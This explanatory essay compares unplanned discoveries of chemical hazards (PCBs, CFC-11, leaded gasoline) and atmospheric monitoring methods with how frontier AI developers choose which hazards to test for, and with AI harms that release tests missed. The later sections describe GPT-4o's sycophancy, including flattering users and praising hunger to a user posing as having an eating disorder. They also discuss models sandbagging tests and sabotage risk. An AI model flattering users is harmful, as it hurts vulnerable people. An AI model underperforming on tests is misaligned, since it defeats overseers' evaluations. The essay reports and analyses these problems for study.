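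New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966) records that Jensen found PCBs in some 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in fish spawn, in a dead eagle from the Stockholm archipelago, and in hair from himself, his wife and their baby daughter. The baby was only five months old, so she had probably got PCBs from her mother, before birth or through milk. Jensen also found PCBs in eagle feathers that a museum had collected before DDT came into general use, which ruled out the obvious explanation that they were breakdown products of DDT.

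### Comparing the discoveries

Jensen's finding resembles three others in which researchers came upon a problem that safety tests had not measured:

| Discovery | Original purpose | Measurement | Who paid | Older record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural lead levels (Patterson) | Dating rocks | Far smaller amounts of lead than before | Government and, for a time, oil companies | Sediment, ice and ancient bones |
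| CFCs in open air (Lovelock) | Tracing summer haze | Parts per trillion | Partly unfunded, partly CFC makers | Manufacturers' production totals |
| PCBs in wildlife (Jensen) | Measuring DDT | Traces of chlorine compounds | A university | Museum feathers |
| Ozone hole (Farman) | Routine ozone readings | A standard instrument | British government | Readings since 1957 |

The first three discoveries depended on instruments far more sensitive than routine tests required. A factory doctor looking for lead poisoning had no reason to measure a thousandth of the usual amount, and a toxicologist who gave dogs 5 percent CFC-12 to breathe had no need to measure it in parts per trillion. Farman's discovery depended more on 27 years of readings from the same place than on sensitive instruments.

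Independent funding is less clearly part of the pattern, because manufacturers paid for some of the work. It may matter more that no manufacturer could stop these researchers from publishing, whereas the Ethyl Corporation could stop the Bureau of Mines.

Almost by definition, most of the researchers behind these unplanned discoveries were studying something else, and nobody has counted the sensitive measurements that found nothing harmful. A more useful comparison is with harms that people found on purpose. Herbert Needleman set out to learn whether lead affected children who seemed well. Doctors in Boston looked for the cause of a rare cancer in young women and traced it to diethylstilbestrol. In 2020 chemists in Washington State explained why coho salmon were dying in city streams after rain. They separated the chemicals that leach from tyres into smaller and smaller groups, tested the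 groups on fish, and identified a substance that forms when a tyre preservative reacts with ozone.

These researchers also had good methods and could publish freely, so a question from another field is not essential to discovery. Good methods and long records are not enough by themselves either. Robert Kehoe had both, but he believed the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural.

The doctors in Boston and the salmon researchers could start from visible illness or death. A slow harm may have no such visible sign, which is one reason to measure what is accumulating before anyone suspects a particular problem.

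### How background monitoring works

Background monitoring means regularly measuring the air far from pollution sources. A reading in a city depends heavily on what people nearby released that day. Air that has crossed an ocean is better mixed, so measuring it shows what is building up over a much larger area.

The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE) and its predecessors have monitored the air since 1978. In *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases*, Western, Rigby and colleagues (2025) use measurements from seven AGAGE stations to estimate worldwide emissions of 42 gases. The stations are in Svalbard, Ireland, Switzerland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania.

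Polluted air sometimes reaches even these places, so a computer program removes the affected readings. For each day, the program fits a smooth curve to the lowest reading from each of the surrounding 121 days and subtracts the curve from the data. Nearby pollution raises readings, so the program uses only the lower half of them to estimate how much readings of clean air normally vary. It discards readings too far from the median, repeats the process, and averages the remaining readings for each month.

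The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a separate network. Staff at 12 remote sites fill pairs of flasks with air about once a week, when the wind is blowing from a clean direction. A laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, analyses the samples. Six of the sites also have instruments that test the air several times a day.

Scientists can compare readings across decades only if the measuring scale stays the same. NOAA's chemists prepare reference gases by weighing the ingredients and repeatedly measure stored cylinders of real air to check for drift. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimate that NOAA's CFC-11 measurements stayed consistent to within 0.1 or 0.2 parts per trillion between 2010 and 2017.

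Scientists can also check the two networks' readings against each other. From 2008 to 2012, some of NOAA's CFC-11 readings fell about 0.2 parts per trillion a year faster than AGAGE's, a difference equal to roughly a tenth of the total decline. The difference became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016.

### From concentrations to emissions

Stations measure how much of a gas is in the air, and scientists work out from this how much people are releasing. Each year, ultraviolet light destroys a share of the CFC-11 equal to one divided by its average lifetime. Emissions must therefore be:

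emissions = yearly change in stock + stock / lifetime

Between 2002 and 2012, the air contained about 247 parts per trillion of CFC-11 on average. If the gas lasts 57.5 years, about 4.3 parts per trillion should have disappeared each year. The measured fall was only 2.1, so new emissions must have replaced the other 2.2. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,400 tonnes, which gives:

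(247 / 57.5 − 2.1) × 24,400 ≈ 54,000 tonnes a year

Montzka and colleagues got the same figure from a model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes: the lower air of each hemisphere and the stratosphere. AGAGE's model has 12 boxes, covering four bands of latitude at each of three heights. A computer searches for the emissions that would best reproduce the stations' readings.

The answer depends on the lifetime, which scientists do not know exactly. With a lifetime of 52 years, the same calculation gives about 65,000 tonnes. Estimates of the change in emissions between two periods are less sensitive to this uncertainty, because an error in the lifetime affects both periods in much the same way.

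### The unexpected CFC-11

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol required all of them to stop by 2010. The gas was still leaking from old insulating foam, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink and its concentration in the air to fall 1.5 to 2 times faster. Instead the concentration kept falling by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year until 2012, then more slowly, by only 1.0 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions in 2014–2016 averaged 67,000 tonnes a year, 13,000 (plus or minus 5,000) more than in the previous decade.

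Changes in atmospheric circulation could also have slowed the decline. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so if less of it gets there, more stays in the lower atmosphere. Montzka's group was still raising this possibility at conferences in 2016.

By 2018 the group had several reasons to think that people were releasing more CFC-11. The difference in its concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, as expected if northern emissions had increased. Other long-lived gases did not show such large or lasting changes. Autumn air reaching Mauna Loa in Hawaii from eastern Asia had long carried high levels of several other industrial gases, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Simulations using actual weather suggested that atmospheric circulation might account for at most half of the estimated increase in emissions.

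Old foam was an unlikely source. If the production reports were accurate, the share of stored CFC-11 that escaped each year would have had to double over 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it.

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show exactly where the gas came from, so scientists turned to stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the suspected source. They used weather data to simulate the path of pollution plumes, as they explained in Dialogue Earth. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

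Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile made a deliberate search. They went to China immediately after the 2018 paper and found that foam makers were widely using CFC-11 illegally, according to the agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. They identified a use for the gas, but the air measurements gave a much better idea of how much was escaping.

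China announced more inspections and stricter enforcement, and emissions fell sharply. Later estimates, which correct for changes in circulation, show the rise and fall:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2018 (China: 2014–2017) | 69,000 | About 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Each global figure could be off by about 10,000 tonnes, mainly because the gas's lifetime is uncertain, but the changes over time are more certain. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (plus or minus 6,000) between 2018 and 2019 alone. Eastern China contributed about 60 percent of the decline from the 2014–2017 average, with a wide margin of error. Other regions had therefore probably been releasing extra CFC-11 too, but scientists could not identify them. Ray Weiss, one of AGAGE's leaders, told the University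 of Bristol (2021) that the treaty's members were responding by expanding measurements in key regions.

Montzka told CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that the episode was "a major test of the Montreal Protocol, and it appears to have passed." Some of the damage is still to come, because foam from the unreported production may contain 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that will leak out over many years. If emissions stay low, this production should add less than 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the air. If emissions had continued at their 2002–2016 average, they would have added about 300 parts per trillion by 2100.

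CFC-11 emissions began rising around 2013 and were back to their earlier level six years later. Companies had been selling CFCs for more than forty years before chemists proposed that the gases destroyed ozone. This comparison overstates the power of monitoring, because by 2013 scientists already knew what CFC-11 did and how fast it should be declining.

### Stored air and human samples

Since 1978, scientists at Cape Grim in Tasmania have stored clean air in steel tanks so that chemists can analyse it later with better instruments. Researchers analysed the stored air in 2007 and 2011 and extended the records of several gases back to years before anyone had monitored them.

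For the northern hemisphere, Western and colleagues had to use a less orderly collection of tanks that various laboratories had filled between 1973 and 2016, often for other purposes. An archive is useful only for substances that stay unchanged in the container. The team reports that very stable gases, such as nitrogen trifluoride, gave good results, but that some others gave odd readings.

Human biomonitoring, the regular measurement of chemicals in people's blood, urine or milk, also becomes more useful when laboratories keep samples. In the late 1990s Swedish chemists analysed stored breast milk for a group of flame retardants called PBDEs, which the people who collected the first samples had not been looking for. Concentrations had doubled about every five years since 1972.

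Blood surveys would have tracked lead from gasoline better than remote air stations, because much of the lead settled near roads and blood lead reflects what people breathe and swallow. The American survey of 1976–1980 recorded the fall in blood lead. If health officials had started such a survey with reliable methods before 1923, they might have seen the rise as well.

### Looking for unknown chemicals

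Most laboratories measure a fixed list of substances. In non-target screening, a chemist records all the signals an instrument can detect in a sample and then tries to identify the unfamiliar ones, much as Jensen did with a few peaks.

The chemist separates the sample with a chromatograph, then measures the masses of its molecules precisely with a mass spectrometer. A precise mass narrows down the possible chemical formulas. Different molecules can share a formula, so the chemist also breaks the molecules apart and compares the fragments with a library of known compounds. To be confident of the answer, the chemist usually needs to run a pure sample of the suspected substance and get the same result.

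A sample of river water can produce thousands of signals, and chemists identify only a minority. They may start with signals that grow stronger each year or that come from molecules containing chlorine or fluorine. They can also keep the digital record and search it again when they suspect a new chemical. The non-target method still misses substances that the preparation removes or the instrument cannot detect.

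### What monitoring misses

Monitoring networks have similar gaps. AGAGE's usual instruments do not separate CFC-113 from CFC-113a, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement. Western and colleagues warn that scientists therefore cannot properly track the emissions of each, although CFC-113a, the rarer of the two, has been increasing.

Special measurements have found rising emissions of CFC-113a and several other CFCs with few or no known uses. Some of these gases form when factories make replacements for CFCs. AFP's *Ozone-depleting CFCs hit record despite ban* (2023) explains that gaps in national data make it hard to tell where the emissions come from. Total emissions of the main synthetic ozone-depleting gases were nevertheless the lowest on record in 2023, according to Western and colleagues.

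A rising concentration also does not show whether a substance is harmful. Dichloromethane, a solvent that the Montreal Protocol does not control, roughly doubled in the air between 2008 and 2023, to 41.5 parts per trillion. Atmospheric chemists take this rise seriously because they already know that chlorine destroys ozone. Lovelock saw CFCs accumulating before anyone had made that connection. Jensen's measurements showed where PCBs had gone, but researchers needed further studies to learn how the chemicals affected wildlife.

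### Threats to funding in 2025 and 2026

The science magazine Eos reported that the Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal for NOAA, released in 2025, included the line "Total, Climate Research: $0." The proposal would also have ended funding for the agency's partnerships with universities. Dzombak (2025) wrote in the *New York Times* that it would close four observatories, including Mauna Loa, where the CFC-11 team had found its clue about eastern Asia. Former NOAA administrator Richard Spinrad told Mongabay (2025) that the agency's Boulder laboratory was the "gold standard" for analysing and calibrating such measurements.

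AGAGE may also have been at risk, because it relies partly on NASA. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that the administration wanted to cut NASA's budget from $25 billion to $19 billion.

If the networks had stopped measuring between 2012 and 2017, scientists would have had no direct record of when the decline in CFC-11 slowed. Restarting the instruments later could not have filled the gap unless someone had stored air samples from those years.

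Early in 2026 congressional lawmakers released a spending package that largely rejected the deepest of the proposed science cuts, Eos reported. But in May 2026 the National Science Foundation announced that it would dismantle most of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a separate network of more than 900 ocean sensors. Hammerschlag (2026), in *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation’s coastlines*, reports that the network had cost 386 million dollars to build and had collected data continuously for over a decade.

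## Which hazards frontier AI is tested for, 2023 to 2026

Much like chemical regulators, companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, keep a list of dangers to test for and change it as they learn more. They publish these lists in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, in 2024.

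### How a framework works

A framework starts with hazard categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each category, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to pose a serious danger. Evaluations test whether a model reaches the threshold. If it does, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further.

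Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities. Evaluators first work out how the model could cause harm. They then design substitute tasks that should show whether it could cause that harm, and try hard to get the model to complete them. If it succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds safeguards; otherwise, the developer assumes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

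*Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes three common methods. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that evaluators can repeat on many models. In red-teaming, people attack a model or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. In a controlled trial, one group might attempt steps in making a pathogen with a model's help, while another attempts them with only web search.

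The result of such a trial depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, and one of Anthropic's thresholds uses the AI models of 2023 as the baseline. If evaluators compared a new model with today's tools, help from other AI models would raise the control group's results, and the new model might appear to add little. Robert Kehoe's control groups gave a false baseline in the same way, because they already had lead in their bodies. A fixed date avoids this error in principle, but evaluators in 2026 cannot easily recreate the internet of 2021.

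### Two decisions in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack by itself on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model is Critical.

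On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on a coming model, Astra, until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Early tests had suggested that Astra might be rated Critical. OpenAI gathered more evidence and announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that with the right tools and access the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

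This is good evidence for testing against a list of hazards, because OpenAI had described the danger long before it had a model that posed it. But the 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had decided.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, crossed one of the company's thresholds at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) determined that it did not. But the company acknowledged in the model's system card, the report on its tests and behaviour, that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It also called the judgement "more subjective than we would like." Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required a similar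 analysis only for models that had crossed the threshold.

### What is on the lists

The companies' lists overlap a good deal with each other and with the list in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

| Framework | Hazard categories | Main changes since the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI; automated research | Added AI research in 2024 and later a separate threshold for sabotage; dropped the self-replication threshold in 2024 and later nuclear and radiological weapons |
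| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Dropped persuasion; moved self-replication and nuclear and radiological threats to a research list |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, revised April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; AI research; harmful manipulation; AI that undermines human control | Added loss of human control in February 2025 and manipulation that September |
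| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | First version |

Google DeepMind (2025) also described a more systematic process for identifying risks, and in April 2026 it added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains. OpenAI's list may change soon, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its framework.

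The clearest disagreement is over persuasion. OpenAI had rated its models for persuasive ability since 2023. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped doing so under its risk framework, when recent models had already reached "medium" risk. Under the old rules, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025). The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules against using its products for political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

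Some safety experts praised the new framework for its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others had concerns about it. Within six months, the EU Code and Google DeepMind had both put manipulation on their lists. This shows that developers and regulators can treat manipulation as a hazard category, though not that anyone can measure it well.

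### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if it meets five conditions. The lead that cars spread through city streets makes a useful test of them, although OpenAI wrote the conditions for AI:

| Condition | What OpenAI means by it | Leaded gasoline in 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path to severe harm | Yes: from exhaust to street air to lungs |
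| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly: chemists could find lead in bodies, but nobody tested for harm to the brain |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possibly: critics feared for whole cities |
| Net new | Existing tools could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost | Probably: lead poisoning was old, but not from traffic |
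| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent or repair it | Yes: nobody could collect the dust again |

CFCs would have failed the first condition in 1930, because no one had identified a path from refrigerators to the ozone layer. Leaded gasoline might have failed only the measurement condition, which therefore tends to exclude paths to harm that people have identified but not measured.

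The conditions may also help explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It had been rating models for persuasion, so it could evidently measure some aspect of it. But if a model slightly shifted the opinions of millions of people over several years, the harm would not be immediate and might be reversible.

OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for dangers that fail a condition, and promises to develop better tests for them. In 2025 these were nuclear and radiological threats, acting independently for long periods, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing differently in tests than in real use. Some of these dangers already affect OpenAI's decisions, even before it has good tests for them. For example, if it cannot overcome sandbagging, it can assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do.

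Putting a hazard on a research list does not ensure that anyone will study it. In 1926 the Surgeon General's committee in effect put the slow effects of leaded gasoline on such a list, but no independent body continued the work.

### When the measurable part stands in for the rest

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could automate research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security. The policy's examples of such fields include energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company tests only whether its models can automate AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess."

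A better reason to watch AI research first is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. But this test could miss a model that was unusually good at designing weapons and only moderately good at AI research. Anthropic's separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons would cover only part of that gap.

Even the ability to automate AI research has been hard to define as a threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the overall rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean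 two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic compares the rate of progress with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research, which guards against a misleading baseline. It revised the threshold's definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if progress from other sources slows enough to offset the gain. Anthropic argues that the existing trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating, but acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

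### Looking beyond the list in the EU Code

The EU Code requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess the four risks in the table and to look for others. They begin by listing risks that a model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw on research and expert opinion, what they know about their own and similar models, and reports of accidents and near misses. They must also consider information from the European Commission's AI Office.

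Signatories then examine the nature and source of each risk, including whether it grows as more people use the model, how fast it could do damage, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. If they conclude a risk is systemic, meaning roughly that it comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do large-scale harm across the EU, they must develop scenarios for it and assess it as they would the four specified risks.

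This procedure is better suited than OpenAI's conditions to channels of harm that have been named but not measured, because a signatory can identify a risk without a good test for it. Persuasion would belong on the first list even if nobody could score it. The procedure could still miss a channel nobody has imagined, since someone has to think of it or notice an accident. The developer also decides which risks to take further, and it has an interest in keeping the list short.

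OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's AI law. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

### Failing a test is weak evidence

Critics of these frameworks make two arguments. The first is that evaluators may underestimate a model's abilities even for a danger they have listed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, also by Barnett and Thiergart, argues that tests can show what a model can do but not what it can't. When researchers first tested GPT-4 Turbo on a set of common software flaws, it exploited only 5 percent of them. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

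Many failed attempts are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row. By the rule of three, its true success rate in that set-up is probably no higher than 1 percent. If better tools would make success 20 times as likely, as in a rise from about 5 to 100 percent, that limit becomes 20 percent. Evaluators usually cannot know how much better the tools could get.

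The Frontier Model Forum says that testing models without guardrails, using every available tool, helps establish an upper bound on their capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart reply that no principled method exists to show that evaluators have found everything a model can do. They accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of a model without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable solution for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had got it to show, or deliberately fail the test.

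They want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and to stop development if they cannot. Joseph Aub similarly wanted proof in 1925 that lead from exhaust was safe before sales of leaded gasoline resumed. This standard is reasonable if a mistake would be catastrophic and permanent. But nobody knows how to prove some of the assumptions, so the rule could halt development indefinitely. The argument is strongest against treating a test that finds no danger as proof of safety. Such a result still makes it less likely that a model is dangerous, if skilled evaluators made a serious attempt.

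### Dangers missing from the list

The other argument concerns hazards that developers never test for. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks in 2025 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The paper was part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction and where Barnett and Thiergart also worked. The three found that companies dealt best with dangers they already understood and made almost no allowance for ones they had missed. Google DeepMind, for instance, set its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

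The best example given by Collman and his co-authors is persuasion. In its policy of March 2025, Anthropic recognised the possible danger of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it in the policy. In the same document, it promised to make a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat untested. They point out that these statements conflict. A developer could justify leaving out persuasion by showing that the risk was small, but not by saying that it did not understand the risk.

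They also warn that abilities tend to improve together. A model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed unlisted ones, and safeguards designed for the listed danger may not protect against the dangers that come with those. For the same reason, a model that does badly on every listed test is less likely to be dangerous in other ways, provided the evaluators have found the limits of its abilities.

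The review recommends that companies estimate the total risk, including the chance that they have overlooked something. Such a number would be hard to defend, just as a chemist in 1930 had almost no basis for estimating the chance that Freon would do some unknown kind of harm. But a company that made even a rough estimate would have to admit that it might have overlooked something. Anthropic has since done part of this. Its 2026 policy calls for regular reports that explain how it chooses which threats to assess and give an overall judgement of the remaining risk.

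There are also figures for safety tests across the whole field. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 benchmarks by the kind of risk they looked for:

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Familiar risks, tested with prepared questions | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected problems that researchers do not yet fully understand | 33 |
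| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety testers rarely consider | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had predicted | 2 |

The third group resembles what was known about CFCs just before 1974, when atmospheric chemists and industrial chemists each knew part of the ozone problem. Yu and colleagues give the example of models that perform worse on data unlike their training data. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem thoroughly, but safety tests seldom cover it.

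One of the two benchmarks in the last group used language models to write many new tests, and found some behaviours that got worse as models grew larger. The other put several models together and found that they could follow one another like a herd. Open-ended tests can find unexpected behaviours, but two examples are too few to show how often they do.

The count is less informative about what the leading companies do, because it covers benchmarks, which usually consist of fixed questions, and leaves out most of what expert red-teamers do privately. It also gives a minor academic test the same weight as a widely used one. More worrying, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34 percent) came with a clear statement of the risks they left out. Adding such a statement takes very little work and would make it harder to mistake a good score for general safety.

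*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to the step before testing, when safety engineers in other industries define what a product is for and who will use it. Toxicologists did this with CFCs, and ran new tests when the gases went from refrigerators into hair spray. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and most existing standards for managing AI risks predate these models.

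Ziosi and colleagues divide the unsolved problems into three types: problems where scientists disagree, problems where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and problems where everyone agrees on what to do but companies do it badly. These call for different remedies. More research might produce a test for persuasion, for example, but would not make a company publish the blind spots it already knows about. The paper does not propose solutions of its own.

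### The case for testing from a list

Developers have good reasons to start with the most serious dangers they know of. A biological weapon could kill millions of people, and evaluators have limited time before each release. A company may also address dangers that its framework leaves out. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it handles other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

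A threshold must also be measurable to bind anyone. If OpenAI had promised only to stop when a model became "too dangerous", outsiders could not have checked whether it kept the promise, and managers under pressure to release could have argued over what that meant. A written description of Critical cyber ability left the company much less room for such arguments with Astra. This is a good argument for measurable thresholds, but it does not justify leaving everything else out of the framework.

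Companies also revise their lists and know that fixed tests have limits. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks." It now has to argue from all the available evidence, which lets evaluators follow up on unexpected findings but gives the company more discretion over the conclusion.

Developers also pay experts, called red-teamers, to explore models without a fixed set of questions. The Frontier Model Forum calls red-teaming effective at "novel risk exploration," though its brief gives no figures on how often red-teamers find a new kind of danger. Red-teamers are likely to notice harmful behaviour that appears within a few hours or weeks of use, but they have little chance of seeing an effect that takes years to appear or shows up only when millions of people use the same model.

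## AI harms that release tests did not measure, 2025 and 2026

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which was then the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT praised the hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

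### The checks on the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Bearing on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good results, but no test that tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious people, plus answers on suicide and health | None |
| Trials by expert staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |
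| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |

The user trial was worse than uninformative because it could count flattery as a success. People often like agreeable answers, so flattery could raise the model's score. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this probably made it more flattering. The company therefore trained the model partly on users' approval and then treated approval as evidence that the model was ready.

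The ratings were only one likely cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, and it believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

Before launching the update, managers had to weigh good test results against the unease of some expert testers. They released it because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call."

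OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a risk, but its release tests did not measure it. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days by watching early use and reading users' feedback. In 1922 a US health official had expected ordinary use to show whether leaded gasoline was dangerous. Relying on ordinary use worked much better for flattery, because a user can see it in a single conversation. OpenAI could also restore the old model in about a day, whereas nobody could recover the lead dust from gasoline.

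The company then added tests for sycophancy, as regulators had added tests after each unexpected chemical harm. It also promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. The promise could matter more than the new tests, because testers can sense a problem before anyone knows how to measure it.

### Emotional dependence and delusions

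By 2025 many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI said it had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made such advice a primary focus. Toxicologists ran new tests when CFCs went into hair spray, but this change came from ChatGPT's users, so there was no new product to prompt a test.

Long, intimate conversations with a chatbot could make some people dependent on it or strengthen their delusions. OpenAI already tested answers about suicide and self-harm, but emotional dependence was another risk that had been named and not measured. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and it listed safeguards in long conversations among the things it needed to improve.

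In October the company published its initial estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also compares an updated GPT-5 with an earlier version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. The third column below applies the percentages to the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had reported in the spring:

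| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Number of people | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 50% | 97% |

These percentages are uncertain because the signs are so rare. A detection system that wrongly flagged 7 healthy users in every 10,000 would report a rate of 0.07 percent even if nobody was ill. It could also miss people who were ill but whose messages showed no signs. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

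The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT causes psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Both are common enough that some users of any very popular product will have them, and someone becoming manic might talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. To find out whether ChatGPT makes people worse, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who use it less or not at all.

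The improvement in the test scores is probably real but hard to interpret. OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the earlier model was bound to do badly. The company also used the same written guides to train the updated model and to judge its answers. It estimated that unsatisfactory answers in actual use had fallen by 65 to 80 percent but did not give the starting rates.

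Psychiatrists and psychologists provided better evidence when they compared more than 1,800 answers from different models. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI recruited these experts, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, but disagreement alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The comparison shows that the answers improved, but it doesn't show whether users' health did.

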